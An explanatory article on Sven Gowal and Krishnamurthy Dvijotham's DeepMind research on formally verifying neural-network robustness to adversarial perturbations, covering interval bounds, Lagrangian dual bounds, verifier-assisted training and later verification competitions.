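# Sven Gowal and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham's work on dual verification of neural networks

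## What the papers set out to prove, and why testing was not enough

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. In 2018 and 2019, Sven Gowal and Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham worked on this problem with a small group of colleagues at the AI company DeepMind in London. Most of their experiments concern image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image and return a score, or logit, for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the classifier's prediction.

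Classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary images and still fail on images that look the same to a person. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network give a wrong output. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, show a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After they change each pixel by at most 0.0078, the network labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

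### Writing the property down

To prove that this cannot happen, one first needs an exact statement of what "this" is. A specification is a stated relation between a network's inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a given set. Most of the group's papers use one form of it. Write $f(x)$ for the list of scores that the network gives to input $x$, and $S$ for the set of inputs. The specification is then

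$$c^\top f(x) + d \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in S,$$

where $c$ is a list of fixed weights, one for each score, and $d$ is a fixed number. In words: a linear function of the outputs is at most zero, whatever input from $S$ goes in.

For an image of a handwritten eight, $S$ can contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. With the weight for "two" set to 1, the weight for "eight" set to −1, and everything else set to zero, the left-hand side is the score for "two" minus the score for "eight". The specification holds if no image in $S$ scores higher for "two" than for "eight". If all nine such specifications hold, one for each wrong digit, then no perturbation within the radius changes the label "eight".

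Other properties can be stated in the same form. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, mention a network whose output should only rise, never fall, when an input rises, and an attacker who may alter only a limited number of pixels. Some properties, such as conservation of energy in a simulated pendulum, cannot be stated this way, and the group needed another paper to handle them.

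### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Researchers normally judge a network on a test set of examples held back from training. The statistical case for this, as Dvijotham and colleagues note, assumes that all examples come independently from the same distribution. Someone who perturbs images on purpose breaks that assumption, so the natural next step is for researchers to attack the network themselves and see whether it makes mistakes.

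The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random image in $S$ and computes how the violation (the left-hand side of the specification) would change with each pixel. It moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the violation, then moves any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. After many such steps, one can restart from another random image. The violation has many local maxima over $S$, and the one PGD reaches depends on where it starts, so it can stop at a low maximum and miss a higher one.

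In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took a small network that seemed robust and attacked an image of an eight with 200 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts, at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found another image, within the same radius, that the network classified as a two. Gowal and colleagues use the same 200 steps and 10 restarts as their standard measure of robustness elsewhere in the paper.

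A single digit isn't enough to estimate how often PGD misses adversarial images, but Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Adversarial training, which feeds the worst images found so far back into the training data, produces networks that hold up much better in practice. It still doesn't guarantee robustness, because the network trains only on the adversarial images that the search finds.

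An attack gives a lower limit on the share of images in a test set that can be broken. If it breaks 5% of them, the true share is at least 5% and may be far higher. A proof gives an upper limit. If one can prove robustness for 90% of the images, no attacker within the radius can break more than the remaining 10%. This upper limit is called the verified error, and it is the main measure in the group's experiments. Pushmeet Kohli, who led the team, made the same distinction in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019), where he said the team wanted a mathematical argument that a system conforms to its specification, and not only a statistical one.

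### The choice that verifiers faced in early 2018

A verifier can treat the specification as an optimization problem and find the largest value of $c^\top f(x) + d$ over $S$. If that maximum is below zero, the specification is true. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that finding the maximum is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network.

Two terms describe what a verifier can promise. It is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if it always settles the question when given enough time, so that it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, found soundness in every method they covered but completeness in only some. (Their survey leaves aside the rounding errors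 of real computer arithmetic, which can in principle spoil a proof that is correct on paper.)

The complete methods of the time relied on general-purpose solvers. Some used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Others used mixed-integer programming, optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Both work best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input through unchanged when it is positive. Once the case for each ReLU is fixed, the whole network becomes linear and the problem becomes easy. But the number of combinations doubles with each undecided ReLU, so 300 of them give $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. A good solver avoids checking most of these, but this is not guaranteed.

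Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) report in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that, until recently, SMT-based verification had worked only for networks of fewer than ten neurons. Their solver, Reluplex, delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases and can often avoid the split altogether. This raised the feasible size by an order of magnitude, enough to check safety properties of a prototype controller for aircraft collision avoidance. Verification had scaled far less well for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) describe the networks in the verification literature as "tiny", typically with a few hundred hidden units.

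Incomplete methods are faster than complete ones but may not give an answer. They replace the exact maximum with an upper bound that is easier to compute. If the bound is below zero, the true maximum must be as well, and the specification is proved. If the bound is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because the specification may be false or the bound may just be too loose. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, report that incomplete methods scale to networks with several hundred thousand parameters, compared with a few thousand for complete methods.

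The second of those figures looks too low. A few months earlier, Gowal and colleagues had run a mixed-integer solver on their own networks, the smallest of which had 471,000 parameters when built for color images. They allowed ten minutes per image and used a looser bound when time ran out. Those networks had been trained to be easy to verify, so the comparison is not quite fair to Qin and colleagues. Still, it suggests that the limit on complete methods depended on a network's training as well as its size.

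### Interval bounds

The simplest incomplete method is interval arithmetic. It appears in all of the group's work, sometimes as the whole method and sometimes as the first step of a more elaborate one. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time, starting from the input, where the limits are the original pixel values minus $\epsilon$ and plus $\epsilon$.

Suppose the values entering a layer lie between $l$ and $u$. An affine layer computes $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a list of constants. Split $W$ into its positive entries $W^+ = \max(W, 0)$ and its negative entries $W^- = \min(W, 0)$. The new limits are

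$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

The reasoning is that an output is lowest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight sits at its upper limit. For the upper limit it is the other way round. An activation function $h$ that never decreases, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, is easier still:

$$l' = h(l), \qquad u' = h(u).$$

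Gowal and colleagues also rewrite the affine step using each interval's midpoint, $\mu = (u + l)/2$, and half-width, $r = (u - l)/2$. The midpoint becomes $W\mu + b$ and the half-width becomes $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of the first version's four, and bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

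The limits are always valid, so the method is sound, but they can be much too wide. Consider a toy network with a single input $x$, nominally 0.5, and two hidden neurons, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.1)$. Let the wrong label's score be $a$ and the right label's score be $2b$. For any positive $x$, the difference $a - 2b$ is exactly −0.2, so the right label always wins. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, interval arithmetic puts $a$ at no more than 1.04 and $b$ at no less than 0.58, which gives an upper bound of −0.12 on the difference and a valid proof. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limits are 1.2 and 0.5, the bound is +0.2, and the proof fails, although the specification still holds. The bound is too wide because $a$ reaches 1.2 only when $x$ is 0.6, while $b$ falls to 0.5 only when $x$ is 0.4, and interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same $x$.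 In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and much of the group's work is about how to handle it.

### The papers and their authors

The work consists of four research papers and a short summary, *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (2019), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues wrote for the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI.

| Date | Paper | Subject | Gowal's place | Marked as main contributors |
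|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Dvijotham and colleagues | A bound from Lagrangian duality | Third of five | – |
| May 2018 | Dvijotham and colleagues | Training a network together with its verifier | Second of seven | Dvijotham, Gowal, Stanforth |
| October 2018 | Gowal and colleagues | Training with interval bounds | First of nine | Gowal, Dvijotham, Stanforth |
| February 2019 | Qin and colleagues | Non-linear specifications | Sixth of nine | Qin, Dvijotham |
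| August 2019 | *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* | Summary of the duality work | First of five | – |

Dvijotham is first or second author on all five papers, Robert Stanforth is also an author on each, and Kohli is always last author. Gowal's role is largest in the two papers on training. The March 2018 paper won the best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which accepted 104 of 337 submissions. The IJCAI summary is a shortened version of that paper with a new title and an added section on training.

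Gowal has since been a lead on the watermarking system for AI-generated images described in Gowal, Bunel and colleagues' *SynthID-Image* (2025). Dvijotham leads work on secure and trustworthy AI agents at Google DeepMind, according to his MATS profile, *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*.

### What the group was aiming for

In their March 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues treat a bug as any behavior inconsistent with a system's specification. They set the field three tasks: testing networks against specifications efficiently, training networks that satisfy them, and proving that the networks do so. When they searched for failures in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, they found in minutes what would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed. In separate work on a 3D navigation task, they found that agents that matched people on average could still fail to reach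 the goal in surprisingly simple mazes. But they wrote that "no amount of testing can formally guarantee" good behavior.

The post ends by listing what was still missing. As AI systems grow, people will find it harder to design good attacks and verifiers by hand, so the authors hoped to have machines learn them, which they had begun to do in their May 2018 paper. They also wanted public tools that ordinary engineers could use, which would take some standardization. They admitted that most research had stuck to small perturbations of images, a good but narrow testbed. And they noted that correct behavior is often hard to state precisely, so future systems may have to work from partial specifications and learn the rest from human feedback.

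Better verification can help close the other gaps, but not that last one. A proof covers only the set $S$ and the inequality that someone wrote down. A network with a valid proof for the eight at $\epsilon = 0.1$ may still misread the same eight when the page is slightly tilted, because a tilt can change some pixels by far more than 0.1.

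## A bound from Lagrangian duality: the 2018 verification paper

On the toy network in the previous section, interval arithmetic failed because it allowed the two neurons to have different inputs. In their March 2018 paper, Dvijotham and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to penalize inconsistencies of this kind. The resulting bound is valid for any choice of multipliers, but bad choices make it loose, while good ones make it much tighter than the interval bound.

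### Deriving the bound

Write $x^0$ for the input. Layer $l$ takes the values $x^l$, computes $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l$, and applies its activation function to get $x^{l+1} = h(z^l)$. For a network with $L$ layers, the largest violation of the specification is

$$\max\; c^\top x^L + d \quad \text{subject to} \quad z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \quad x^{l+1} = h(z^l), \quad x^0 \in S.$$

The equations are what make this hard, because they tie all the neurons together. A Lagrangian relaxation drops them. Each $z^l$ and $x^l$ may now take any value within its interval bounds, and every equation becomes a term in the objective:

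$$c^\top h(z^{L-1}) + d + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (\mu^l)^\top (z^l - W^l x^l - b^l) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} (\lambda^l)^\top (x^{l+1} - h(z^l)).$$

The entries of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are the multipliers, one for each equation. They can be positive or negative, since either side of a violated equation can be the larger one.

When the real network runs on any input in $S$, every equation holds, so every bracket is zero and the expression equals the true violation for that input. The relaxed problem includes all these real runs, along with many impossible ones, so its maximum is at least the true maximum. This property, called weak duality, holds for every choice of multipliers.

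With the multipliers fixed, the relaxed problem is also easy. No hidden neuron's variable shares a term with another's, so one can maximize over each separately:

- Each hidden activation $x^l_k$ has a fixed coefficient, the $k$-th entry of $\lambda^{l-1} - (W^l)^\top \mu^l$. The best value is the upper limit if the coefficient is positive and the lower limit if it is negative.
- Each $z^l_k$ needs the maximum of $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ over one interval. In the last layer, $-c$ takes the place of $\lambda$.
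- The input needs the maximum of a linear function over $S$. If $S$ allows each pixel to change by $\epsilon$, every pixel goes to one of its two limits.

For a ReLU whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the function $\mu z - \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Its maximum must be at an end or at the kink:

$$\max\big(\mu l,\; (\mu - \lambda)u,\; 0\big).$$

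For a sigmoid $\sigma$, one checks the two ends of the interval and also the points where the slope is zero. These points satisfy $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z)) = \mu/\lambda$, which is quadratic in $\sigma(z)$, so there are at most two. Dvijotham and colleagues give similar formulas for tanh and max-pooling. For any other activation function, they cut the interval into small pieces and bound each piece. The method also handles unusual input sets, such as when an attacker may alter only $k$ pixels, in which case one keeps the $k$ changes that contribute most.

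Adding up all these maxima gives the dual bound. Dvijotham and colleagues look for multipliers that make it small with a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. The subgradient for $\mu^l$ is $z^l - W^l x^l - b^l$, the amount by which the equation fails at the values that solved the small problems. Each step moves the multiplier the opposite way, so the same failure adds less to the objective next time. A single step can make the bound worse, but one can keep the best bound found so far and stop when it drops below zero or time runs out, whereas a linear programming solver stopped early may not give a valid bound.

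Narrower interval bounds on the hidden neurons also help, because they allow fewer impossible runs. The same method can tighten these bounds when applied to a hidden neuron instead of the output, and it can again be stopped at any time.

### A worked example

Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and an output equal to their sum. The specification is that the output is at most 1.5. This holds because the output equals $|x|$, which never exceeds 1. The largest violation is therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

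Both hidden neurons have inputs between −1 and 1. With multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the dual bound is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2} \max(-\mu_k,\; 1 + \mu_k,\; 0) + |\mu_1 - \mu_2| - 1.5.$$

| $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ | Each neuron's term | Bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

At zero, there is no penalty for inconsistency. Both neurons take their highest value, which would need $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. The result is the interval bound of 0.5, which is too loose to prove the property. At −0.25 the bound is exactly 0, which is just enough in exact arithmetic but leaves no margin for rounding. At −0.5 it equals the true maximum, and below that it gets worse again.

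The subgradient method finds this quickly. At the start, the solution for both neurons is $z = 1$. The input term is constant, so any $x$ is a solution, and with $x = 0$ both equations fail by 1. Two steps of size 0.25 then take both multipliers from 0 to −0.5.

On the toy network from the previous section, the interval bound was +0.2 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Multipliers of −1 and 2 give a bound of −0.2, which is again the exact answer.

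### What the theorems guarantee

Dvijotham and colleagues prove four theorems. The first is that every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound and that this bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so subgradient steps cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The second theorem concerns ReLU networks. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had replaced each undecided ReLU with a triangle. The neuron's output $y$ must be at least 0, at least $z$, and at most the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of its interval:

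$$y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

This turns verification into a linear program. The theorem shows that for ReLU networks the best dual bound equals the optimum of that program, so the 2018 method gives no tighter bound in this case. It does reach the same bound with less computation, and it gives a valid bound at every step.

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, had started from the same linear program. The multipliers in its standard dual are constrained. To remove the constraints, they compute most of the multipliers in one backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients in training, and leave one adjustable slope for each undecided ReLU. This is fast and fits easily into training, but Dvijotham and colleagues point out that finding the best slopes is no longer a convex problem.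 Their own version leaves every multiplier free, keeps the problem convex, and also covers smooth activation functions.

The last two theorems address a different question: when can one find the true maximum itself? Verification is NP-hard even for a single hidden layer of sigmoid neurons when each pixel may vary separately. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore look at one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to $\epsilon$. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the violation, $\nu$ its length at the original input, and $M$ a limit on how fast it can change. The third theorem states that if $\epsilon < \nu/(2M)$, the iteration

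$$x^{k+1} = x^{\mathrm{nom}} + \epsilon\, \frac{g(x^k)}{\|g(x^k)\|}$$

converges to the true maximum from the original input $x^{\mathrm{nom}}$. This is essentially an attack, and at small enough radii the attack is provably perfect.

For larger radii, the fourth theorem replaces the violation with its second-order approximation, which semidefinite programming (optimization over matrices) can maximize exactly. The answer is off by at most $\kappa\epsilon^3$, where $\kappa$ depends on the weights and the activation function, so halving the radius cuts the error limit by a factor of eight. Dvijotham and colleagues say that these two results need strong assumptions and don't immediately apply to most practical situations. The results exclude ReLUs and deep networks, and they limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation, whereas the paper's image experiments limit the change to each pixel.

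### The experiments

The second theorem reduces the ReLU case to a known method, so Dvijotham and colleagues focus their experiments on sigmoid and tanh networks. For each network, they plot the verified error and, below it, the share of images on which an attack succeeded.

On MNIST, they compared their bound with the semidefinite method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), from *Certified defenses against adversarial examples*. Each method had 300 seconds for each pair of an image and a wrong label. The dual bound nearly met the attack curve for changes of up to 2 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.008 of the full range. The semidefinite method gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. It also doesn't apply to networks with more than one hidden layer.

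The time limit is a generous 300 seconds for each of nine wrong labels, so a test set of 10,000 images could take 312 days on one machine. In its next paper, the group trained a second network to predict the multipliers to reduce this time.

Dvijotham and colleagues then verified adversarially trained networks. To their knowledge, one of these gave the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, though they call that model's quality "rather poor". They also acknowledge that Raghunathan and colleagues and Wong and Kolter had stronger results at larger radii, around 0.1, or 26 pixel steps. But those results came from networks trained to minimize the verification bound. The dual method doesn't require such training, so it can check a network already trained by someone else. The gap in radius still suggests that training for verifiability mattered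 more than a better verifier, and the group's later work supports this.

Two further experiments had less familiar specifications. In one, a network predicted whether a GitHub repository would pass 40 commits within 250 days, updating its prediction as data came in. An attacker could change the input features by up to 3% at each time step, and the aim was to bound how often the prediction could flip. Dvijotham and colleagues used the dual bound to find which predictions the attacker could reach on each day, then used dynamic programming to find the sequence with the most flips. On average across 100 repositories the network had not seen, early predictions were easy to attack because little information was available by then.

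In the other experiment, an attacker divided a fixed perturbation budget between two handwritten digits to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. The upper bound stayed close to the best attack on an adversarially trained sigmoid network. The published curve covers only one randomly chosen pair of digits, so it demonstrates that the method can handle such a specification more than how well it does so in general. (A later paper from the group bounds the expected error of such a sum, which is harder.)

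### A limit that better multipliers cannot pass

The bound can be too loose even with optimal multipliers. For example, suppose a network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The true maximum is 2, and interval arithmetic gives 4. The upper edges of the two triangles add up to $x_1 + 2$, so the linear program gives 3, and by the second theorem no multipliers can do better. The dual method therefore cannot prove the true specification "output at most 2.5".

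The triangle describes each neuron separately, but lowering the bound requires facts about both neurons together. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, including Wong and Kolter's, relax one neuron at a time, and that none of them can beat the best convex relaxation of single neurons. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual reaches this optimum for both ReLUs and smooth activation functions.

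Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solutions only slightly narrowed the gap between verified error and the error found by attacks, which suggests that poor optimization in the faster verifiers was not the main cause of the gap. This is strong evidence that better multipliers alone would not help much, at least on networks like these.

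### Faster multipliers, then branching

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, including Dvijotham and Kohli, later sped up the optimization in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020). They make two copies of each layer's values, one for the layer that produces them and one for the layer that uses them, and put multipliers only on the requirement that the copies agree. Each small problem now contains a whole layer with its relaxed activation function, so fewer equations need multipliers. The bounds are provably at least as tight as those from the 2018 dual, and one can still stop the optimization at any time. For ReLU networks, the best bound either method can achieve is the optimum of the same linear program, so the gain is in speed, helped by computations that run well on graphics processors.

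Getting past the limit requires branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases and bounds each one. In the example above, one can split on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. If the sum is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the relaxed maximum is 2. If it is positive, the bound is still 3, so one splits again on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. Both halves then give 2, so three cases are enough to prove the specification. With enough splits the method is complete for ReLU networks, although the number of cases can grow exponentially.

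Each case needs its own bound, so speed matters a lot. The leading verifiers use CROWN, which passes linear upper and lower bounds backward through the network and is closely related to Wong and Kolter's backward pass. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the ReLU slopes by gradient ascent. The lack of convexity that Dvijotham and colleagues had objected to turned out to be tolerable in practice, because every choice of slopes still gives a valid bound and GPUs can try many quickly.

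*Beta-CROWN* (2021), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also uses Lagrangian multipliers. Splitting a neuron adds a condition such as $z \ge 0$, which ordinary backward passes cannot fully use. Beta-CROWN attaches a non-negative multiplier to each condition and optimizes it along with the slopes. Weak duality again ensures that any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound.

### Where verifiers stand in 2025 and 2026

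The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on standard problems and hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods just described, won every edition from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound.

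α,β-CROWN's 2025 results give a sense of scale. A problem counts as settled if the tool proved the specification or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
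| VGGNet-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance problems derive from the ones Reluplex tackled. Some originally took days or never finished, and the time limit is now 116 seconds. The VGGNet-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the 18 specifications allow only one pixel to change. The transformers and residual networks look harder partly because the test organizers had removed problems that plain CROWN could prove.

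The competition has also shown that software can produce wrong proofs even when the method it implements is sound. One 2025 test consisted of 50 false specifications with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. When the judges allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth, they counted 12 wrong proofs from the runner-up, NeuralSAT, and 18 from another tool, CORA.

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck came close behind with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

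SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of branching because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in fewer tests.

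The largest network in 2026 was still VGGNet-16. The test on text, safeNLP, covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes sentence embeddings (lists of numbers representing sentences) as input, but not the language model that produces them.

Even fairly small networks can be too hard to verify in the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. It did worst on a widened seven-layer network tested on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, where it failed to finish on 14% of the images.

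## Training a network together with its verifier, and the simpler method that overtook it

Training goes through tens of thousands of images many times, and the March 2018 verifier's search for good multipliers was far too slow to repeat at every step. In May 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues replaced the search with a second neural network that outputs the multipliers directly. They called the method predictor-verifier training (PVT).

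A neural network can predict the multipliers used in a proof, even though its output is approximate, because every choice of multipliers in the 2018 dual gives a valid bound. A bad prediction only makes the bound looser. If the multipliers had to satisfy constraints or be optimal, a small error could make the bound invalid. The method assumes that the best multipliers for different images have enough in common for a network to learn the pattern.

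### How predictor-verifier training works

The predictor $P$, with weights $w$, is the classifier. The verifier $V$, with weights $\theta$, takes the predictor's activations $a$ and the label $y$, and outputs multipliers. Write $\zeta(\lambda; x, w)$ for the dual bound that multipliers $\lambda$ give on image $x$. Training minimizes the average of

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(P(x;w), y\big) + \kappa \log\big(1 + e^{\zeta(V(a,y;\theta);\,x,\,w)}\big).$$

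Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the right label scores far above the others. The second term grows with the bound on the violation, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two. (The paper prints the second term as $\log(1+\zeta)$, which is undefined once the bound falls to −1. Gowal and colleagues later described it as a softplus, which is the form above.)

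Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a batch of images and compute interval bounds for every neuron.
2. Run the verifier to get multipliers, and compute the dual bound from them.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss, which tightens the bound.
4. Adjust $w$ to lower the same loss, which makes the predictor more accurate and easier to verify.

Dvijotham and colleagues found that they had to raise $\epsilon$ gradually from zero over the first half of training. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they chose $\kappa = 1$, which removes the ordinary loss. The network still learns to classify because the bound also covers the original image.

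They tried three designs for the verifier:

- The constant verifier outputs zero for every multiplier, which gives the plain interval bound, and has nothing to learn.
- The direct verifier has a small two-layer network for each layer of the predictor. It predicts that layer's multipliers from the layer's inputs and the label, independently of the other layers.
- The backward-forward verifier passes information between layers, following the structure of the dual bound.

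That structure is a chain. For a predictor with $K$ layers, the bound is a sum in which each term involves the multipliers of at most two neighboring layers:

$$f_0(\lambda_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} f_k(\lambda_{k-1}, \lambda_k) + f_K(\lambda_{K-1}).$$

In principle, dynamic programming can minimize such a sum. It works backward from the last layer, recording the lowest total over the later layers for each value of $\lambda_k$, then works forward to choose the best multipliers. The lowest total may have no closed formula as a function of $\lambda_k$, so the backward-forward verifier uses small networks to approximate both passes.

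### What it achieved

The table compares networks of similar architecture. "PGD error" is the share of test images that the network got wrong under attack.

| Dataset and $\epsilon$ | Training method | Ordinary error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial training | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | PVT | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
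| SVHN, 0.01 | Adversarial training | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| | PVT | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Adversarial training | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| | PVT | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

PVT beat Wong and Kolter's method on every measure and trained much faster. It matched their MNIST result in 6 minutes, while their training took 5 hours on a slightly weaker graphics processor. Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speedup at about 25 times after adjusting for the hardware. The resulting networks were also quick to verify, with 15 milliseconds per test image giving nearly the best bound available.

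PVT reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, the PVT network misclassified more than half of them, compared with 26% for the same architecture with standard training.

Dvijotham and colleagues say that this network is the first to achieve a non-trivial verified bound on CIFAR-10. Two months earlier, the March paper had made much the same claim about a different network, which had been trained adversarially and verified afterward. The two claims conflict as worded, but both could be true if the March bound was the first for any CIFAR-10 network and the May bound was the first for a network trained to be verifiable.

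### A verifier that does nothing

A comparison of the three designs, all with $\kappa = 1$, raised doubts about whether the second network was worth having. The verified errors in this comparison come directly from the verifier's multipliers, with no further optimization.

| Dataset | Constant | Direct | Backward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |
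| CIFAR-10 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |

Dvijotham and colleagues point out that the constant verifier is the worst in every row, but it trails the best design by only 0.56 percentage points on MNIST and 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Its 72.21% on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 73.33% in the main results, where $\kappa$ was 0.5, although its ordinary error was 60%. So the choice of $\kappa$ mattered more on CIFAR-10 than the choice of multipliers. The evidence for the learned verifier is stronger on SVHN, where the backward-forward design also cut ordinary error from 24.80% to 16.59%.

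### Training with interval bounds alone

In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues dropped the multipliers and trained with only interval bounds, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP). Others had tried this and got unstable training and weaker results. Gowal and colleagues changed the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the training schedule.

Their loss uses worst-case logits, written $\hat z(\epsilon)$: the right label gets the lower limit of its score, and every wrong label gets its upper limit. If the right label's score lies between 4 and 6 and a wrong label's between 1 and 3, the loss sees scores of 4 and 3. No single image may produce both, but no allowed image can do worse. The full loss is

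$$\kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y),$$

where $z$ holds the ordinary scores. The role of $\kappa$ is the reverse of its role in PVT.

They also merged the last layer with the specification. Suppose a hidden neuron $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the wrong label scores $h$ and the right label scores $h + 0.5$. Bounding the two scores separately allows a difference as large as $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the proof fails. Subtracting the two formulas first gives exactly $-0.5$, so the proof succeeds. In the dual formulation, merging sets the multipliers of the last layer to $-c$ and all the others to zero, so they kept one useful set of multipliers, chosen by hand.

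The schedule starts with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training, and then gradually lowers $\kappa$ and raises $\epsilon$. Without the gradual rise in $\epsilon$, no MNIST network at a radius of 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, the same as always predicting the digit 1. The final training radius can be larger than the one used in testing. For example, the best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

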